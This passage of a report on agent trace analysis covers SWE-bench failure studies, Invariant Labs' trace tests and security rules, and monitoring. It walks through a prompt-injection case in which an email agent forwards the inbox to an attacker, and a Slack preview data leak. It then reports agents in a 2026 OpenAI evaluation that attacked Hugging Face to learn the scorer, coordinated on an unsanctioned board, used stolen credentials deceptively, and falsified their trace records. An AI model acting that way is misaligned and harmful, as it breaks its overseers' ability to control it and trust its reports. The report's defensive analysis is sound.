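Sample size also affects the findings. In a first test of the method on 2,000 runs, repeated commands seemed to make almost no difference (52.3%) and long thinking at the start seemed to predict failure (59.5%). On 77,169 runs, repeated commands were one of the stronger signals, and the effect of long thinking almost vanished (51.0%). This is a reason for caution about Bouzenia and Pradel's 120 runs, and about general claims from any few hundred traces. A small sample can still be enough to find a broken tool, as it was for the web agent's dropdown menus.

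### Finding the right code and still failing

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on SWE-bench and found that they identified the faulty file in 72% to 81% of failed runs. Finding the file is only the first step, because the issue's text may reveal which file is involved, and a file can contain thousands of lines. Still, better search tools alone would not fix most of these failures.

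*Coherence Collapse* (2026), a DAPLab project at Columbia University, focuses on this kind of failure. It compares an agent's steps with the final result to separate runs that never reached the relevant code from runs that reached it but lost coherence over later edits.

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) also points to reasoning as the main weakness. The researchers read 150 failed attempts and sorted the causes into 25 types. Most of the agents' failures came from flawed reasoning and what they call "cognitive deadlocks", in which the agent cannot get past its own mistaken approach. They propose adding a second agent to supervise the first and suggest a change of strategy. Because they examined only failures, the study does not show how often successful agents reason badly and recover.

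These failures are hard to find with filters like the ones Invariant Labs built. If an agent misunderstands the issue, makes one tidy edit and stops, its trace has no repeated calls and perhaps no error messages, so it looks much like the trace of a successful run.

### Passing runs with poor process

An agent can also work badly and still produce a patch that passes. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 2,614 OpenHands runs with eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Forty-seven of the tasks had enough successful runs to build a reference for how a good solution proceeds. Of the 1,136 successful runs on those tasks, the method classified 229 as ideal, 785 as solid and 122, or 10.7%, as "Lucky Passes".

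In a Lucky Pass, the agent breaks things that worked before, retries blindly, never checks its patch, or explores, edits and tests in a confused order. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Ranking the models by process quality gave a different order from ranking them by success rate.

"Lucky" describes how the agent reached its patch, and the patch itself may be good. An agent with an unusual but sound approach could also get a low mark, because the references come from other successful runs. Still, *AgentLens* shows that blind retries occur in successful runs, so anyone who reads only failures would miss them. Those runs matter to developers because the same habits may make the agent fail a harder task, and because companies train new models on successful traces.

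*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) applies a program called TraceProbe to 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified from five agent set-ups. Agents with almost the same success rate differed widely in how many steps they took, how often they undid their own edits and how much work they wasted.

### SWE-bench Verified in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified is still widely used, but specialists no longer treat its scores as a reliable measure of software engineering ability. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the research group Epoch AI, carries the label "Flawed". The group runs the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, by Epoch AI researchers Brand and Denain (2025), had already described the benchmark as one of the best public tests of coding agents, but limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

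*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined the shortcomings of SWE-bench's hand-written tests, which can pass patches that do not resolve the issue. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed passing patches from five models, with the original human patches for comparison, and would have rejected many of the models' patches.

Scores from different sources are also hard to compare. OpenHands' *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained* notes that the same model can score several points lower on one chart than on another because the charts use different rules. SWE-bench's website now addresses this with a default view of Verified that shows every model in the same simple scaffold.

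SWE-bench remains useful for studying traces, though its leaderboard has become less useful. Many agents have attempted the same 500 tasks, and their traces are public, so researchers can compare how different agents handle the same task. A company's private logs rarely allow this because each job usually occurs only once.

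## Turning trace findings into tests and security checks

A company whose jobs rarely repeat can create repetition by giving its agent the same task after every change. After fixing a bug in ordinary software, programmers similarly keep a test, a small program that fails if the bug comes back. Invariant Labs' Testing library brought this practice to agents. Invariant Labs' analyzer, released earlier in 2024, searches traces for forbidden patterns and can stop an agent mid-run.

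### Writing tests for an agent

A test in the library is a Python function that loads a trace and makes assertions about its messages and tool calls, all of which must be true for the test to pass. In the example from Invariant Labs' *Invariant testing*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the agent answers that it is 75°F and sunny in London. The test uses GPT-4o to extract the locations from the answer, then asserts that there is exactly one and that it is Paris. Only the second assertion fails. The error report points to the agent's message and gives the expected and actual values. If the developer adds the option `--push`, the result also appears in Explorer with the offending words marked.

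The test would have passed if the agent had answered that it was 75°F and sunny in Paris, even though the trace contains no tool call and the agent might have invented the temperature. A stricter test would also assert that the agent called a weather tool for Paris and that its answer matches the tool's output. The original test could also reject a good answer, for instance if GPT-4o counted "Paris, France" as two locations.

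An example in Invariant Labs' *Writing Tests* has a worse gap. The user asks for the files in the `tmp` directory, the agent describes "the current directory", and the test asserts that the answer contains the word "current". The test passes, although nothing in the trace shows that the two directories are the same. The example only illustrates the syntax, but a real test like it would pass even if the agent had described the wrong directory.

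The library also has soft assertions, which log a warning without failing the test. Invariant Labs suggests them for properties such as the number of tool calls. They also suit checks for repeated commands, since many coding agents that repeat a command early still succeed.

Both examples check a conversation written into the test file, so they can't show whether a new version of the agent behaves worse. To find out, the developer has to run the agent again and test the new trace. To guard against the search box fault, for example, a test could have the agent search the map twice and assert that the box then contains only the second query. One run may not be enough, because agents vary from run to run. If a fault appears in a fifth of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it, and three runs still have a 51% chance of missing it.

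Testing and Explorer can prevent "capability regressions", as Petrache and Beurer-Kellner promised in Invariant Labs' release announcement, but only in tasks that the tests cover. The guidance that Gan and colleagues added to their web agent's prompt fixed some tasks but broke others, and a developer who tested only the repaired tasks would not have noticed.

Invariant Labs' *Computer Use Agents* describes "global assertions", which the agent must never violate, whatever the prompt. The analyzer's security rules work in much the same way.

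### A rule against leaking email

Invariant Labs' *Invariant Analyzer for AI Agent Traces* includes an example in which a user asks an email assistant to reply to a message from Peter. The agent calls `get_inbox` and receives two messages. In one, Peter asks whether the user is free tomorrow. In the other, an attacker tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent reads. The agent then calls `send_email` with the attacker as recipient and "User Inbox" as the subject.

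The developer's rule forbids emails to anyone but Peter once the agent has seen the inbox. A pair of tool calls violates it if one comes before the other, the earlier one is `get_inbox`, and the later one is `send_email` to someone other than Peter. The analyzer checks every pair of tool calls in the trace. This trace has only one pair, which meets all three conditions, so the analyzer reports a violation and identifies the email as the cause. A run with 50 tool calls would have 1,225 pairs, which a computer can still check quickly.

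*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer et al., 2024) defines such rules mathematically. A rule consists of variables and conditions, and it applies to a trace if the analyzer can match each variable to an event so that every condition is true. The condition *a* → *b* is true if event *a* comes before event *b* in the trace.

The arrow checks only the order of events, although it is meant to track the flow of information. If the agent reads the inbox and then invites Anna to lunch, the rule forbids the invitation even if nothing in it came from the inbox. But an attacker can't evade the rule by rewording the injection or disguising the stolen text, because the rule doesn't depend on the wording of either.

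Balunović and colleagues contrasted this with programs that try to recognise injections. They gave one such detector five lines of customer feedback, and it flagged a harmless comment but missed the only malicious one. Five lines are too few to measure the detector's accuracy.

The researchers had also found a real leak in two widely used agent products. The agent read customer feedback in a spreadsheet and sent a summary to its own user on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Although the message never left the company, an attacker could use the feedback to make the agent include a link with the spreadsheet's contents in its address. Slack opened the link to show a preview, which sent the contents to the attacker's server. Both providers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. A rule can block Slack messages with previews once the agent has read a spreadsheet, but only if the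 person writing it knows that previews can leak data.

### What the formal guarantee covers

Balunović and colleagues guarantee that any action the analyzer approves violates none of the policy's rules, but not that the rules are right. Two of the paper's example policies are written backwards. One is supposed to stop an agent from running risky code after visiting an untrusted website, but its pattern matches visits to `trusted.com`. The other is supposed to allow emails about a document with personal information only to the document's owner, but it raises an error when the recipient is the owner and lets emails to everyone else through. These are probably slips in examples rather than rules anyone used, but the analyzer would enforce them as written.

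The analyzer's documentation has a subtler error in a rule meant to block emails to addresses outside a company, `acme.com`, once the agent has read the inbox. The pattern only checks whether the part of the address after the @ sign begins with `acme.com`, so the rule would allow an email to an attacker's address at `acme.com.attacker.example`. Rules therefore need their own tests, including both traces they should block and traces they should allow.

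### Finding a fault or stopping an action

The analyzer can detect in a finished trace that the agent sent the inbox to an attacker, but it can't unsend the email. The developer can then only fix the agent and limit the damage.

To prevent the email, the developer builds the analyzer's `Monitor` into the agent's loop. Before the scaffold runs a tool call the model has requested, the monitor receives the pending call and the events so far. If the call would break a rule, the monitor raises an error and the tool does not run. *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024), Invariant Labs' blog version of the paper, suggests returning the error to the agent or asking a person to confirm the action.

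A rule that is useful for scanning can be too strict for live use, where a false alarm blocks legitimate work. In a scan, it only takes someone a few minutes to read. *Tool-loop detection*, from the documentation for the agent program OpenClaw, describes a guard against repeated tool calls that is off by default for this reason. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model for reasoning about the trade-off between how secure an agent's planner is and how much it can still express.

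Invariant Labs later moved live checking into Gateway, so that developers no longer had to build it into each agent, and applied it to tools connected through MCP. The company's *Invariant Agent Security* describes the resulting service and gives an example rule that blocks an email if an earlier tool output contained sensitive data. This is more convenient than blocking every email after the agent reads the inbox, but it depends on a detector, and if the detector misses a confidential document, the email goes out. The company also promised that the service "blocks prompt injections", although its researchers had argued in 2024 that nobody could rely on recognising them.

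### Does debugging make agents safer?

Balunović had argued in Invariant Labs' July 2024 web-agent post that one inspection process should serve both reliability and safety. He reasoned that errors become more numerous and varied as companies use agents on a larger scale. Programs can often reliably detect errors such as loops and invented details, so developers can fix them before they do harm. Invariant Labs was building tools for this purpose, as Balunović noted, so the company stood to gain if readers agreed. The analyzer's documentation also presents looping and data leaks as problems for the same scanner.

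The point about scale is sound, since an agent that makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 runs will make about ten a day if a company runs it 10,000 times a day. The claim about reliable detection is weaker. Earlier in the same post, Balunović called hallucination potentially "very subtle and hard to detect", and most of the loops that Gan and colleagues later found were not exact repeats of one action.

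Reliability and safety overlap. The web agent that invented a customer's name also submitted a form when the user had asked only for a draft, which was both a bug and an unauthorised action. A person reading the trace would find both the invented name and the submission, and a rule requiring the user's approval before the agent submits a form would prevent the submission.

A security check has to be much more reliable than a debugging filter. A filter that finds 90% of an agent's loops is very useful, because the developer can learn the cause from those. But an attacker can keep trying until one attack gets through, so a defence that stops 90% of attacks may give little protection. Invariant's strict rules were a response to this problem, so experience with debugging filters is weak evidence of how well the rules would stop attackers.

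In Snyk's announcement of the purchase, Fischer called for more oversight but did not claim that finding ordinary bugs would make agents safe, so that call supports only part of the argument.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, argues in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review. It lists both mistakes and unauthorised actions as things to detect. It also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers know little about how well they work.

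### Reconstructing a real attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 traces and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

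OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the records showed that about 1,200 had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The traces included the models' written reasoning, from which the investigators inferred the agents' aims, which a list of affected computers could not have shown. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

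This is strong evidence that traces are useful for safety, because people can learn from them what happened. But the investigation began more than two weeks after the attack, so it doesn't show that inspecting the traces earlier would have prevented the attack.

The investigation also involved far more text than Balunović could have read himself. Many of the traces ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Over six days at OpenAI, the investigators used roughly $400,000 in free model credits and left much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. In one trace, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised the trace did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive.

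Some of the records were incomplete or false. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the main week. In at least 96 traces, about 7%, agents had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this trick, but could not rule out subtler uses. Such tampering would also defeat Invariant's checks, because the analyzer would check the command in the trace instead of the one that ran. To trust a trace, a developer needs to record it somewhere the agent can't reach.

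### Unforeseen actions and hidden reasons

A rule against agents exchanging messages would have helped at OpenAI only if its author had known about the channel they used. The agents also divided the work, so one trace might contain only a small part of a plan. Balunović and colleagues designed their analyzer for a single sequence of events and left multi-agent systems to future work. Scanning old traces can suggest new rules, but someone first has to notice the behaviour and decide to forbid it.

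Even a complete trace may not show why a model acted, because the reasoning in it is text that the model wrote and may leave out what led to the action. The OpenAI agents often discussed cheating openly, which made their motives easier to study. Yet METR was unsure why they seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning, and the investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

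Rules about actions don't depend on the model's reasons. The email rule blocks a message to the attacker whether the model followed the injected instructions, misunderstood the user or had a reason it never wrote down. But a developer who wants to stop the agent from trying again in another way still needs to know the reason.
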